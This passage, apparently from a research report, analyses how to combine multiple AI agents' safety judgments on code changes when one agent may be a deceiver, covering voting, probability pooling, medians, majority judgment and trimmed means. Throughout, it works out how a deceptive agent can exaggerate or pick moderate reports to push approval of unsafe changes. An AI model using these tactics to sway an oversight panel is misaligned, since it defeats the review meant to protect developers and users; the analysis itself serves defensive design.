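| Task | Majority vote | Correlation method | Weighted by estimated accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between two responses | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
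| Who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvement over a majority vote was consistent across 16 combinations of models and larger when the models were weaker. On MMLU, however, a developer who knew which of the four models was best would have got more accurate answers by using it alone.

A third option is to weight each vote by the agent's confidence on that question. The choice of weight can change the outcome. Suppose one agent approves a change with confidence 0.99 and two reject it with confidence 0.60. If the weights are the confidences themselves, rejection wins by 1.20 to 0.99. If the weights are log-odds, approval wins by 4.60 to 0.81. Weighting by raw confidence seldom gives a different result from a plain majority, because the weights range only from 0.5 to 1.

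On a yes-or-no question, voting with log-odds weights always gives the same decision as multiplying the agents' odds. Both methods therefore make full use of honest agents' confidence but set no limit on a deceiver's influence.

Weighting honest agents' estimates by their confidence may not help much either. Talebirad and colleagues weighted each estimate by the probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer. In an initial analysis, they found no significant benefit over weighting every estimate equally.

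### Overconfident agents

Confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. Suppose four agents are right 70% of the time and correctly report 0.7 for whichever answer they favour. A fifth is right only 60% of the time but always reports 0.99. All are honest and their errors are independent. If safe and unsafe changes are equally common, the procedures have these chances of making the right decision at a threshold of 0.5:

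| Procedure | Fifth agent reports 0.99 | Fifth agent reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81% | 81% |
| Linear pooling | 69% | 81% |
| Geometric or multiplicative pooling | 60% | 81% |

Under geometric or multiplicative pooling, the overconfident agent always determines the group's answer, because its log-odds of 4.60 outweigh the other four agents' combined 3.39. The group is therefore exactly as accurate as this agent, its least accurate member. Linear pooling reduces the loss of accuracy, and voting prevents it because votes don't include the agent's confidence. Taking the median report gives the same 81% accuracy as voting, since the median is above 0.5 exactly when most of the reports are.

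An honest but overconfident agent affects the pool in much the same way as a deceptive one. Limiting the influence of extreme reports therefore has some value even when nobody lies, and it reduces accuracy less than a comparison among perfectly calibrated agents would suggest.

Developers can correct overconfidence if they have a record of outcomes. If the fifth agent's reports of 0.99 prove right 60% of the time, the system can replace them with 0.6. This works best when each agent gets its own correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers the opposite of extremizing, which can make the group's forecast less extreme. But this applies one correction to the whole pool, so it doesn't show which agent made the forecast extreme.

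### Errors the agents share

Condorcet's theorem promises near-certainty to large groups only if their errors are independent, and agents with similar training probably share some of their mistakes.

Suppose each agent misjudges 30% of changes, and 20% of changes contain something that misleads every agent. On the remaining 80%, each agent errs independently one time in eight. A majority of five is then wrong 21% of the time, compared with 16% if all errors were independent. A majority of 21 is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 3%. Adding more agents can't bring the error below 20%. Combining probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that has been misled may be as confident as one that is right, and multiplying the reports would turn a shared mistake into near-certainty.

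Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a group is really worth. They use a standard formula from survey statistics,

*N*_eff = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 independent ones and thirty are worth 1.9. The number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case.

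In the experiments, up to thirty copies of a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Thirty agents had an effective size of about 1.2. The copies agreed almost completely before the debate began, so there was little disagreement for discussion to remove. On open-ended mathematics problems, thirty agents had an effective size of 1.8 when they debated and about 6 when each revised its own answer alone, but the two methods were about equally accurate. Mixing three families of models raised the upper limit on effective size for the multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 to 1.9.

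These figures measure agreement of any kind, and two strong models may agree mostly because both are right, which is not a defect. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found a fixed ceiling when they measured the correlation between the agents' mistakes, even on the mathematics problems where answers had varied more. They advise varying the models, because changing how copies of one model communicate had little effect on accuracy.

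An aggregation method can also estimate the correlations between judges and allow for them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with ten models as judges on three tasks. The method learns from unlabelled examples how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, and whether this depends on the right answer. It then discounts agreement that the judges would probably have reached anyway.

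| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

The weighted votes in this table assume that the judges' errors are independent. On the first two tasks, weighting by reliability alone made almost no difference, while also allowing for correlation added about ten points. Allowing for correlation requires enough past cases to estimate many parameters, and the estimates may stop being valid if someone replaces a judge or changes the instructions.

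Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring correlation can reduce accuracy in a group of any size. Suppose the judges are divided on unsafe changes, leaning towards rejection, but nearly unanimous on safe ones. They approve four in five safe changes and reject the rest. A nearly unanimous rejection therefore suggests that the change is safe, but a rule that assumes independence treats it as overwhelming evidence of danger. If half of all changes are safe, that rule is wrong about 10% of the time however many judges there are, even though each judge is better than chance. A rule that accounts for this pattern makes almost no mistakes in a large group.

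When the majority shares a mistake, the evidence against it may appear only in a minority's reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and finds the steps where they diverge. A separate model, the auditor, compares the arguments at each such step and chooses a branch. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, this was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Majority voting fails by definition when the majority is wrong but some agent is right. On school mathematics problems of this kind, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time.

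The auditor can do this because it sees the agents' reasons, which votes and probabilities don't contain. But Yang and colleagues warn that a model in this role may side with the more popular branch even when its argument is weaker, and they trained theirs to resist this. A deceptive auditor, like any deceptive judge, could also choose any answer that at least one agent has argued for.

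## Average scores, medians and when exaggeration pays

The accuracy figures for honest agents depend on each agent reporting what it believes. An agent that cares about the group's result may have a reason to report something else. For example, the sincere agent in profile A believed 0.60 but gained by reporting 1.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best report for any member of a group that averages its members' reports. Let *b* be the result the member wants, *n* the number of members, and *S* the sum of the other members' reports divided by *n*. The member's report can set the result anywhere from *S* to *S* + 1/*n*.

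- If *b* is below this range, the best report is 0.
- If *b* is above this range, the best report is 1.
- If *b* is within the range, the best report is *n*(*b* − *S*), which gives the member exactly what it wants.

In profile A, the honest reports sum to 1.60, so *S* is 0.32 and the fifth agent can move the average to any value from 0.32 to 0.52. An agent that wants 0.60 therefore reports 1, and one that wants 0.50 reports 5 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.90. Reporting its true view is best only if that view is 0, 1 or the average of the other reports.

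### When everyone exaggerates

Once one agent reports 1, agents that find the result too high have a reason to report 0, and others may respond in turn. An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing its own. Renault and Trannoy prove that every equilibrium gives the same result. Agents that want a higher result report 1, and those that want a lower one report 0. Only an agent that wants exactly this result may report something in between.

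With equal weights, the equilibrium result is the median of a list containing the *n* results that the agents want and the fixed numbers 1/*n*, 2/*n*, ..., (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose five agents want 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Adding 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 makes nine numbers, and their median is 0.40. At equilibrium, the agents that want 0.45 and 0.60 report 1 and the other three report 0, so the mean is 0.40. Sincere reports would have given 0.44. The result is close to the sincere one, but the reports are useless as opinions because an agent that wanted 0.45 gave a perfect score.

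The distortion can be larger, but Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that in a large group it is at most about 0.21. Suppose 71% of the members want 0.71 and the rest want 0. The sincere mean is about 0.50, but in equilibrium everyone in the larger faction reports 1, which raises the mean to 0.71. If the sincere mean is below 0.25 or above 0.75, the distortion can exceed the gap between the sincere mean and the median.

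There is some evidence that people behave this way. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose which schools receive it, so each firm in effect votes on how to divide the money. Renault and Trannoy note that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one school. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which participants misreported only mildly, and the results fell between those predicted for sincere and for strategic reporting. In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) had groups of five people choose a number by different rules. Participants exaggerated when the group took the mean and reported more sincerely when it took the median. A language model that simply answers the question it is asked may not exaggerate, but one with a stake in the result has the same incentive to exaggerate as these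 people.

Galton, who reported the guesses about the ox, objected to the mean in 1907. Louis and colleagues recall his complaint that it gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

### Moulin's theorem

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate if members have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if each member has one favourite result, its peak, and never prefers a result further from the peak to a nearer one on the same side. Members may rank results on opposite sides of the peak in either order, so a member with a peak at 0.6 may prefer 0.9 to 0.5 or the reverse.

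Suppose five agents have peaks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and report them. The median is 0.5. The agent at 0.7 would prefer a higher result, but any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 lowers it. Similarly, the agent at 0.4 would prefer a lower result, but it can only leave the median unchanged or raise it. The agent at 0.5 already gets the result it prefers.

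Moulin's general theorem, from *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), is that an anonymous rule (one that treats members equally) is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when its result is the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 fixed values. These fixed values are often called phantom voters because they act like ballots that never change.

The fixed values are the rule's results when every member reports 0 or 1. Under an anonymous rule, these results depend only on how many members report 1, which can be any number from 0 to *n*, so there are *n* + 1 fixed values. Whatever the reports, if one is above the result, raising it to 1 can't change the result, since otherwise some member could gain by misreporting. Similarly, if a report is below the result, lowering it to 0 can't change the result. If no report equals the result, every report can therefore be moved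 to 0 or 1 without changing the result, so the result must be one of the fixed values.

If the group must also adopt any number that all its members report, the lowest fixed value has to be 0 and the highest 1. Those two cancel out, which leaves *n* − 1 values for the developers to choose. A group of five has four such values, and different choices give quite different rules. The table applies some of these rules to profile B, in which the reports are 0.05, 0.10, 0.55, 0.55 and the deceiver's 1.

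| Fixed values | What the rule returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | The middle report | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | The second-lowest report | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The lowest report | 0.05 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, unless all reports are on the same side of it | 0.30 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | The uniform median | 0.55 |

For the last row, the nine numbers in order are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, **0.55**, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. The fifth, 0.55, is the result.

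With a threshold of 0.5, the second, third and fourth rules reject the unsafe change, but they also make it easier to block a good one. Under the second-lowest rule, a deceiver that reports 0 can block a good change if just one honest agent reports a score below the threshold, and under the lowest-report rule it can do so alone.

The uniform median uses the same fixed numbers as the equilibrium under the mean. When reports are sincere, it therefore gives the result that the mean would give after everyone had exaggerated, and developers can still read the reports as opinions.

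Weymark's *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011) extended Moulin's results to any set of numbers, so they also apply to whole-number scores from 0 to 10. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), when preferences are single-peaked, no group of members can gain by misreporting together under any strategyproof rule of this kind.

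### The median as a majority vote

In a group with an odd number of agents, comparing the median report with a threshold gives the same decision as a majority vote in which each agent approves if its own report meets that threshold. With five agents, the median is at least 0.5 exactly when three or more of them report at least 0.5, which is a majority.

The median is 0.40 in profile A and 0.55 in profile B, so the group rejects the change in A and approves it in B, as it did by vote. The median is a graded result, but a decision based on it discards the same information as a vote.

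The median also wins a majority vote against any other number. If someone proposes a lower number, the median member and everyone with a higher score will vote against it, and the same applies in reverse to a higher number. Theorists call an option that beats every other in this way a Condorcet winner, and *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) calls it remarkable that the median chooses this option.

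When everyone in an odd-sized group exaggerates, the mean with a threshold of 0.5 also gives the majority's decision, because the uniform median is at least 0.5 exactly when most of the reports are. This helps in profile A, where the result falls from 0.52 to 0.40 and the group rejects the unsafe change, but it does harm in profile B. There, the two agents that want 0.55 raise their reports to about 0.88, the two that oppose the change lower theirs to 0, and the mean rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The group then approves a change it would have rejected if the honest agents had reported sincerely.

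Groups with an even number of members need a rule for the two middle reports. Taking the lower one gives the same decision as requiring a strict majority. If the group averages them instead, the decision no longer corresponds to a vote, and agents can again gain by exaggerating. For example, if four agents report 0.10, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, the average of the middle two is 0.525, but the agent at 0.60 can raise it to 0.60 by reporting 0.75.

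### How far one member can move a median

In an odd group, a deceiver can move the median only between the two middle honest reports. In profile A, both are 0.40, so the deceiver has no influence. In profile B, they are 0.10 and 0.55, so it can move the result by 0.45, more than twice as far as under the mean. The table shows the lowest and highest results a deceiver can produce in a group of five.

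| Honest reports | Mean | Median | Uniform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A: 0.40, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Profile B: 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Confident, even split: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The median never leaves the range of the honest reports, even on a scale with no upper limit. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its worst-case bound is poor. If two honest agents report 0 and two report 1, the deceiver's report is the median, so the deceiver can set the result anywhere from 0 to 1.

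The uniform median has a better bound. Its result is the highest number *y* for which the share of members reporting at least *y* is at least *y*. One member can change any such share by at most 1/*n* and so can move the result by at most 1/*n*, the same limit as for the mean. The uniform median is also strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. It still approves the change in profile B, because at a threshold of 0.5 it always agrees with the majority.

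At higher thresholds, the two medians can lead to different decisions. Suppose four honest agents report 0.95, and a fifth, also honest, finds a serious flaw and reports 0.001. With a threshold of 0.9, the change passes under the median (0.95) but fails under the uniform median (0.80) and the mean (0.76). At this threshold, a change passes under the uniform median only if all five agents report at least 0.9, so any one of them can veto it.

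Strategyproofness can also make a rule less accurate, because removing the incentive to exaggerate may require ignoring useful information. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, models members with private information, each of whom would change its preferred result if it knew what the others know. If the information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the best limits on what members may report, the mean is better for the group as a whole than the median. This holds for groups of any size, even though the members report strategically.

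### Probabilities over several outcomes

Reviewers may have to say more than whether a change is safe. Suppose each agent divides its probability among "no flaw", "minor flaw" and "serious flaw". These outcomes are ordered, and Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, argue that a measure of distance between opinions should reflect that order. Under the usual measures, an agent certain of no flaw is as far from a group certain of a minor flaw as from a group certain of a serious flaw.

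Laraki and Varloot work instead with the probability that the outcome is no worse than a given level. Here the levels are "no flaw" and "no worse than a minor flaw". They call a rule level-strategyproof if no member can, at any level, bring the group's probability closer to the one that member wants by misreporting. Members then have no reason to exaggerate, even if they don't know which level the decision will depend on.

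The anonymous rules that meet this condition apply Moulin's formula separately at each level. Laraki and Varloot single out the middlemost rule, which takes the plain median at each level, and the proportional rule, which takes the uniform median. With three agents, the proportional rule's fixed values are 1/3 and 2/3.

| | No flaw | Minor flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
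| Agents 2 and 3, each | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Linear pooling | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Middlemost rule | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Proportional rule | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The proportional rule takes the median of the agents' reported probabilities and the numbers 1/3 and 2/3. The agents' probabilities of "no flaw" are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, so the median is 1/3. Their probabilities of "no worse than a minor flaw" are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30, and the median is again 1/3. The group's probability of a minor flaw is the difference between the two medians, which is 0, although every agent gave a minor flaw a positive probability.

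The middlemost rule avoids this odd result. Laraki and Varloot study anonymous level-strategyproof rules that never rule out a range of outcomes every member thinks possible and always keep certainties that all members share. They prove that the only such rules are those that take the report of a fixed rank at each level, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest.

But the middlemost rule can ignore a minority completely. If four agents are certain there is no flaw and a fifth is certain there is a serious one, the middlemost rule gives a serious flaw a probability of 0, while the proportional rule gives it 0.2. Laraki and Varloot prefer the proportional rule. They don't consider its odd result a problem if the decision depends only on whether the outcome passes some level, because the group never assigns a probability of 0 to a level that every member considers possible.

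Unlike linear pooling, neither rule satisfies eventwise independence. Suppose the agents keep their probabilities for a minor flaw at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, but shift all their probability for a serious flaw to "no flaw". Under the proportional rule, the combined probability of a minor flaw then rises from 0 to 0.20.

Laraki and Varloot prove that the only rules that are both independent and level-strategyproof are dictatorships, which give one member all the weight. With more than two outcomes, every independent rule is a linear pool, and any member with a weight between 0 and 1 can gain by exaggerating.

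A level-strategyproof rule also protects against only certain kinds of member. Other researchers have designed rules for members that measure dissatisfaction by adding up the differences between two opinions outcome by outcome, ignoring the outcomes' order. Laraki and Varloot prove that, with four or more outcomes, no rule that preserves shared certainties is strategyproof for both kinds of member unless it is a dictatorship. Developers would have to know how a member measures its dissatisfaction before choosing a rule that stops it from exaggerating.

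### Majority judgment and its critics

Majority judgment applies the median to words instead of numbers. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed it for elections and competitions. Each voter gives every candidate a grade, such as "good" or "poor". The median of a candidate's grades is called the majority-grade, and the candidate with the highest majority-grade wins. If candidates tie, the method compares the grades next to the median. Agents could use it to choose among several patches. Since each patch gets its own grade, the group's ranking can't form a cycle, and adding another patch doesn't change the order of the rest.

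In *Beyond Numbers*, Boyer-Kassem recommends majority judgment for factual questions when experts can't give precise probabilities. He argues that counting the supporters of each hypothesis can select the one with worse grades. Suppose three scientists grade hypotheses A and B as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | fair | good |
| Bob | poor | fair |
| Carmen | excellent | poor |

Alice and Bob both prefer B, so B wins a majority vote. But A's grades are excellent, fair and poor, while B's are good, fair and poor, so A's are better as a set. For this reason, Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, reject majority rule even for elections with two candidates.

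The critics consider this a reason to distrust the method. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, describes 101 voters who grade two candidates out of 20:

| | 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Candidate B | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The median is 9 for A and 10 for B, so B wins although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. If the last voter had given A 10 and B 9, A would have won. One deceptive voter can therefore overturn a choice on which all the honest voters agree. In a majority vote between A and B, that voter's ballot would make no difference.

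In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants, and A wins with a median of "quite good" against B's "acceptable". Two more friends arrive and grade A "excellent" and B "very good". Their grades leave A's median unchanged but raise B's to "good", so two people who prefer A make B win by taking part. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) gives a similar example with four grades and notes that Balinski and Laraki proved this can't happen with three. Balinski rejected Laslier's criticism in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, calling his article "a very strange description" of the method.

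Laslier's most important point for a group with a deceiver is that the median's protection applies to grading one candidate, not to choosing among several. A voter that wants A's majority-grade to match its own opinion can do no better than report it. But a voter that wants A to beat B may gain by grading A higher and B lower than it thinks they deserve. Boyer-Kassem cites a theorem by Balinski and Laraki that no ranking method meeting a list of basic conditions can prevent this completely.

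Majority judgment limits such manipulation. Laraki and Varloot consider a voter that grades B at least as high as A when A's majority-grade is higher. That voter may be able to raise B's majority-grade or lower A's, but not both. Boyer-Kassem adds that, of the methods meeting the basic conditions, only majority judgment is strategyproof for polarised pairs. A pair of options is polarised if no voter grades both higher than another voter does. On these pairs, however, majority judgment gives the same result as a majority vote.

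### Goals and beliefs

All of these guarantees concern what a member wants the group to say. Laraki and Varloot's guarantee is that each expert's best strategy is to report its "preferred output". If an agent wants the group to share its opinion, its preferred output is its belief, so its best strategy under a strategyproof rule is to report that belief. A deceiver wants the group to say something other than what the deceiver believes, so its best strategy is to report that instead.

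The median therefore fails in profile B for the same reason as the majority vote. The deceiver truthfully reports its goal, 1, which gives a median of 0.55. If it had reported its belief, 0.05, the median would have been 0.10.

Balinski and Laraki, in a book quoted in the lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, insist that the grades judges give are "assuredly not their preferences". A judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. This describes an honest judge well, but the rule doesn't prevent judges from basing their grades on their preferences.

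The gap matters for the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, which Laraki and Varloot use to motivate their work. They point to conflicts of interest among the experts on these committees, whose recommendations the agency follows about 70% of the time. An expert who owns shares in a drug's maker may be in the same position as Dietrich and List's oil company owner, in which case the expert's best report under a level-strategyproof rule is that the drug is safe.

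Choosing different fixed values can't solve this. Suppose two agents both want the group to say 1, but one believes 0.05 and the other 0.90. They rank the possible results the same way, so under any rule the same reports are best for both, and no one can tell from those reports which agent believes what. Paying agents for accuracy once the outcome is known could give them a reason to report their beliefs, but Laraki and Varloot deal with cases where such payments are impossible.

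A deceiver's preferences may not be single-peaked. Suppose the two middle honest reports are 0.30 and 0.60, and the deceiver wants the median to be as far from 0.5 as possible, with 1 as its favourite result. If it reports 1, the median is 0.60, which is 0.10 away from 0.5. If it reports 0, the median is 0.30, which is 0.20 away. Its best report is therefore 0, at the opposite end of the scale from its favourite result, so its report no longer reveals even its goal.

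Honest agents benefit from a strategyproof rule because they have no reason to exaggerate and developers can take their reports at face value. But they also lose a way to counter the deceiver. Under the mean, one honest agent in profile A could undo the deceiver's lie by reporting 0. In profile B, the agent that believes 0.10 can't lower the median by reporting 0, because its report is already below the median.

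## Discarding the most extreme reports

The truncated mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest. It is a compromise between the mean, which counts every report in full, and the median, which uses only the middle one. In a group of five, *k* = 0 gives the mean and *k* = 2 gives the median, so the only new case is *k* = 1, which some sports use to combine judges' scores.

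In profile A, the reports are 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and the deceiver's 1. Dropping 0.35 and 1 leaves three reports with a mean of 0.42. In profile B, dropping 0.05 and 1 leaves 0.10, 0.55 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.40. The group therefore rejects the unsafe change in both profiles, whereas the plain mean approved it in A and the majority vote approved it in B.

### How a discarded report still counts

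Two successes don't make the truncated mean safe. Suppose the honest reports are 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, and the deceiver believes 0.20.

1. If the deceiver reports 0.20, the group drops 0.10 and one of the 0.55s. The other three reports average 0.40, and the group rejects the change.
2. If the deceiver reports 1, the group drops 0.10 and the 1. The other three reports average 0.52, and the group approves the change.

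The group discards the lie as the highest report, so it keeps an honest 0.55 that it would otherwise have discarded. The deceiver's true belief of 0.20 is left out because the deceiver never reported it. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, describe the same effect in judging panels, where a judge can raise an athlete's average with a top score that the panel then discards.

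The deceiver doesn't have to stand out either. In this example, a report of 0.55 has the same effect as a report of 1, and 0.50 is enough for approval.

One deceiver in a group of five can make the result the average of either the three highest or the three lowest honest reports. It can therefore move the result by a third of the gap between the highest and lowest honest reports, which is at most 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the mean and 1 for the median. But with an approval threshold of 0.5, a deceiver can force approval only when it could also do so under the mean. The three highest honest reports must sum to at least 1.5, and adding the deceiver's 1 gives at least 2.5, which is enough for the mean of all five to reach 0.5.

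### Trimming in fault-tolerant computing

Computer scientists have long used trimming to help machines agree on a number, such as the time or a sensor reading, when some of the machines may be faulty. In 1986, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues proved in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that if at most *k* values are false, every value left after dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest lies within the range of the honest values. A false value above all the honest ones must be among the *k* highest, so trimming removes it however extreme it is, and the same holds at the bottom. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) relies on the same fact to fit a statistical model across many computers.

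A program that collects all the reports in one place needs only more than 2*k* reports, so that some are left to average. Dolev and colleagues needed the total number of machines to be more than three times the number of faulty ones, because each machine collected its own set of values and a faulty machine could send different values to different recipients. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on distributed computing, one of four machines receives 0, 0, 1 and 1 while another receives 0, 1, 1 and 1. After dropping one value from each end and taking the midpoint, the first machine has 0.5 and the second has 1. They still disagree, but each round at least halves the spread of the honest machines' values.

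For a temperature or a clock, any value within the honest range is usually good enough. It may not be enough for a yes-or-no decision, because the threshold may lie inside that range. In the example above, the honest reports run from 0.10 to 0.55, so the result could fall on either side of 0.5 and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee determines the decision only if all the honest agents are on the same side of the threshold, as they are in profile A.

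### Guo and Kong's model

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) asked whether any rule can do better than the truncated mean. Their model covers votes, not probabilities.

1. A change is either safe or unsafe, and each honest agent votes on it according to its own evidence. All honest agents are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way.
2. Up to *k* of the *n* agents are deceivers. They know whether the change is safe, see the honest votes and can coordinate.
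3. The rule sees only the number of votes to approve, and returns a number from 0 to 1.
4. The loss is the distance between that number and the truth, which is 1 for a safe change and 0 for an unsafe one.
5. The rule's regret is its expected loss minus that of an ideal aggregator, which sees only the honest votes and knows exactly how they relate to the truth.

The goal is to minimize the largest possible regret. Guo and Kong use regret instead of loss because every rule does badly when the agents know nothing, so the largest possible loss can't separate good rules from bad ones.

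When the reports are votes, the truncated mean removes *k* approvals and *k* rejections and returns the share of approvals among the rest. With five agents and *k* = 1, it returns 0 if at most one agent approves, 1/3 if two approve, 2/3 if three approve, and 1 if four or five approve.

To see what the deceiver can achieve, suppose half of all changes are safe, each of four honest agents is right 70% of the time, and their errors are correlated as follows.

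| Change | Honest approvals | How often | Deceiver votes to | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 60% | reject | 4 |
| Safe | 1 | 40% | reject | 1 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 40% | approve | 4 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 60% | approve | 1 |

The ideal aggregator is never wrong here, because a change is always safe if it gets one or four honest approvals and always unsafe if it gets none or three. But the group only ever sees one or four approvals. A change with four approvals is safe 60% of the time, and a change with one is unsafe 60% of the time. No rule can therefore have an expected loss below 0.40, and because the ideal aggregator's loss is zero, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.40.

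### When the truncated mean is the best rule

Guo and Kong prove that the truncated mean achieves this limit, because no other pattern of errors gives it a higher regret. If *e* is the honest agents' average error rate and *γ* is the share of deceivers in the group, its largest regret is

*e*(1 − *γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*).

With an error rate of 30%, the regret is 0.30 with no deceivers, 0.34 with one deceiver in ten agents, 0.40 with one in five and 0.45 with one in four. For a given proportion of deceivers, the size of the group makes no difference. A hundred agents with twenty deceivers have the same guarantee as five with one, because in the worst case the honest agents make their mistakes together.

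The truncated mean is optimal only up to a certain share of deceivers, *γ*. If half of all changes are safe and honest agents judge safe and unsafe changes correctly with the same probability *p*, Guo and Kong's conditions reduce to *γ* ≤ 1 − 1/(2*p*). The limit is 17% when honest agents are right 60% of the time, 29% when they are right 70% of the time and 44% when they are right 90% of the time. Above this limit, the best guarantee comes from ignoring the agents and always giving the same answer.

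These guarantees are very conservative because they hold for any correlation between the honest agents' errors. If four honest agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote that includes one deceiver who always votes for the wrong answer is still right 65% of the time.

### Guessing the number of deceivers

To choose *k*, developers must guess how many agents are deceptive. Guo and Kong find that regret rises roughly in proportion to the error in that guess. The table gives the largest possible regret in their model for a group of five agents. As before, honest agents are right 70% of the time and half the changes are safe.

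| Votes dropped at each end | No deceiver | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 (majority vote) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Trimming to protect against one deceiver therefore lowers the largest regret by 0.04 if the deceiver exists and raises it by 0.08 if it doesn't. By this measure, trimming is worth using only if a deceiver is fairly likely.

The majority vote does badly because it discards the size of the majority. Suppose there are four honest agents. When a change is safe, exactly two of them approve it 60% of the time and all four approve it the other 40%. When a change is unsafe, exactly three approve it 40% of the time and none approve it the other 60%. One deceiver can then make the majority wrong half the time, although an ideal aggregator would always be right.

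### Squared error

The best rule changes if the loss is the squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score. Squared loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it favours cautious answers. Guo and Kong prove that a group can do no better than always answering 0.5 if it knows neither how accurate its agents are nor how common safe changes are. If it knows only how common safe changes are, it should always report that frequency.

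If the group knows both, the best rule again returns one fixed value for up to *k* approvals and a higher one for at least *n* − *k*, rising in a straight line between them. For five agents, one deceiver and an honest accuracy of 70%, the two values are 0.40 and 0.60, instead of 0 and 1 as before. This matches the worked case above, in which four approvals meant a 60% chance that the change was safe. At a threshold of 0.9, such a group would never approve anything. Its largest regret is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. If the honest agents are right 90% of the time, the two values are 0.13 and 0.87.

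### Random decisions

The truncated mean may return 2/3, but a code-review system has to approve or reject. Applying a threshold of 0.5 loses the truncated mean's better guarantee and gives the same result as an ordinary majority vote, because removing equal numbers of approvals and rejections never changes which side is ahead.

Guo and Kong show how a group can randomise its decision so that its chance of being wrong equals the truncated mean's expected loss. The group removes *k* approvals and *k* rejections, then picks one of the remaining votes at random and follows it. With three approvals out of five and *k* = 1, two approvals and one rejection remain, so the group approves with probability 2/3. In the pattern that made the majority wrong half the time, the random rule is wrong 40% of the time.

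The method extends to choices among several options. In Guo and Kong's example, ten experts favour one option, five favour another and two favour a third, and there may be three deceivers. Removing up to three votes from each option leaves seven, two and none, so the group chooses the first option with probability 7/9 and the second with probability 2/9.

Randomness suits a decision the group makes only once. If a programmer can resubmit a rejected change and the agents vote as before, a change with two approvals out of five has a 1/3 chance of passing each time, and a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. To prevent this, the system would have to store its random choice for each change. People may also find it hard to accept a random choice that overrules the group's majority.

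### An experiment with image classifiers

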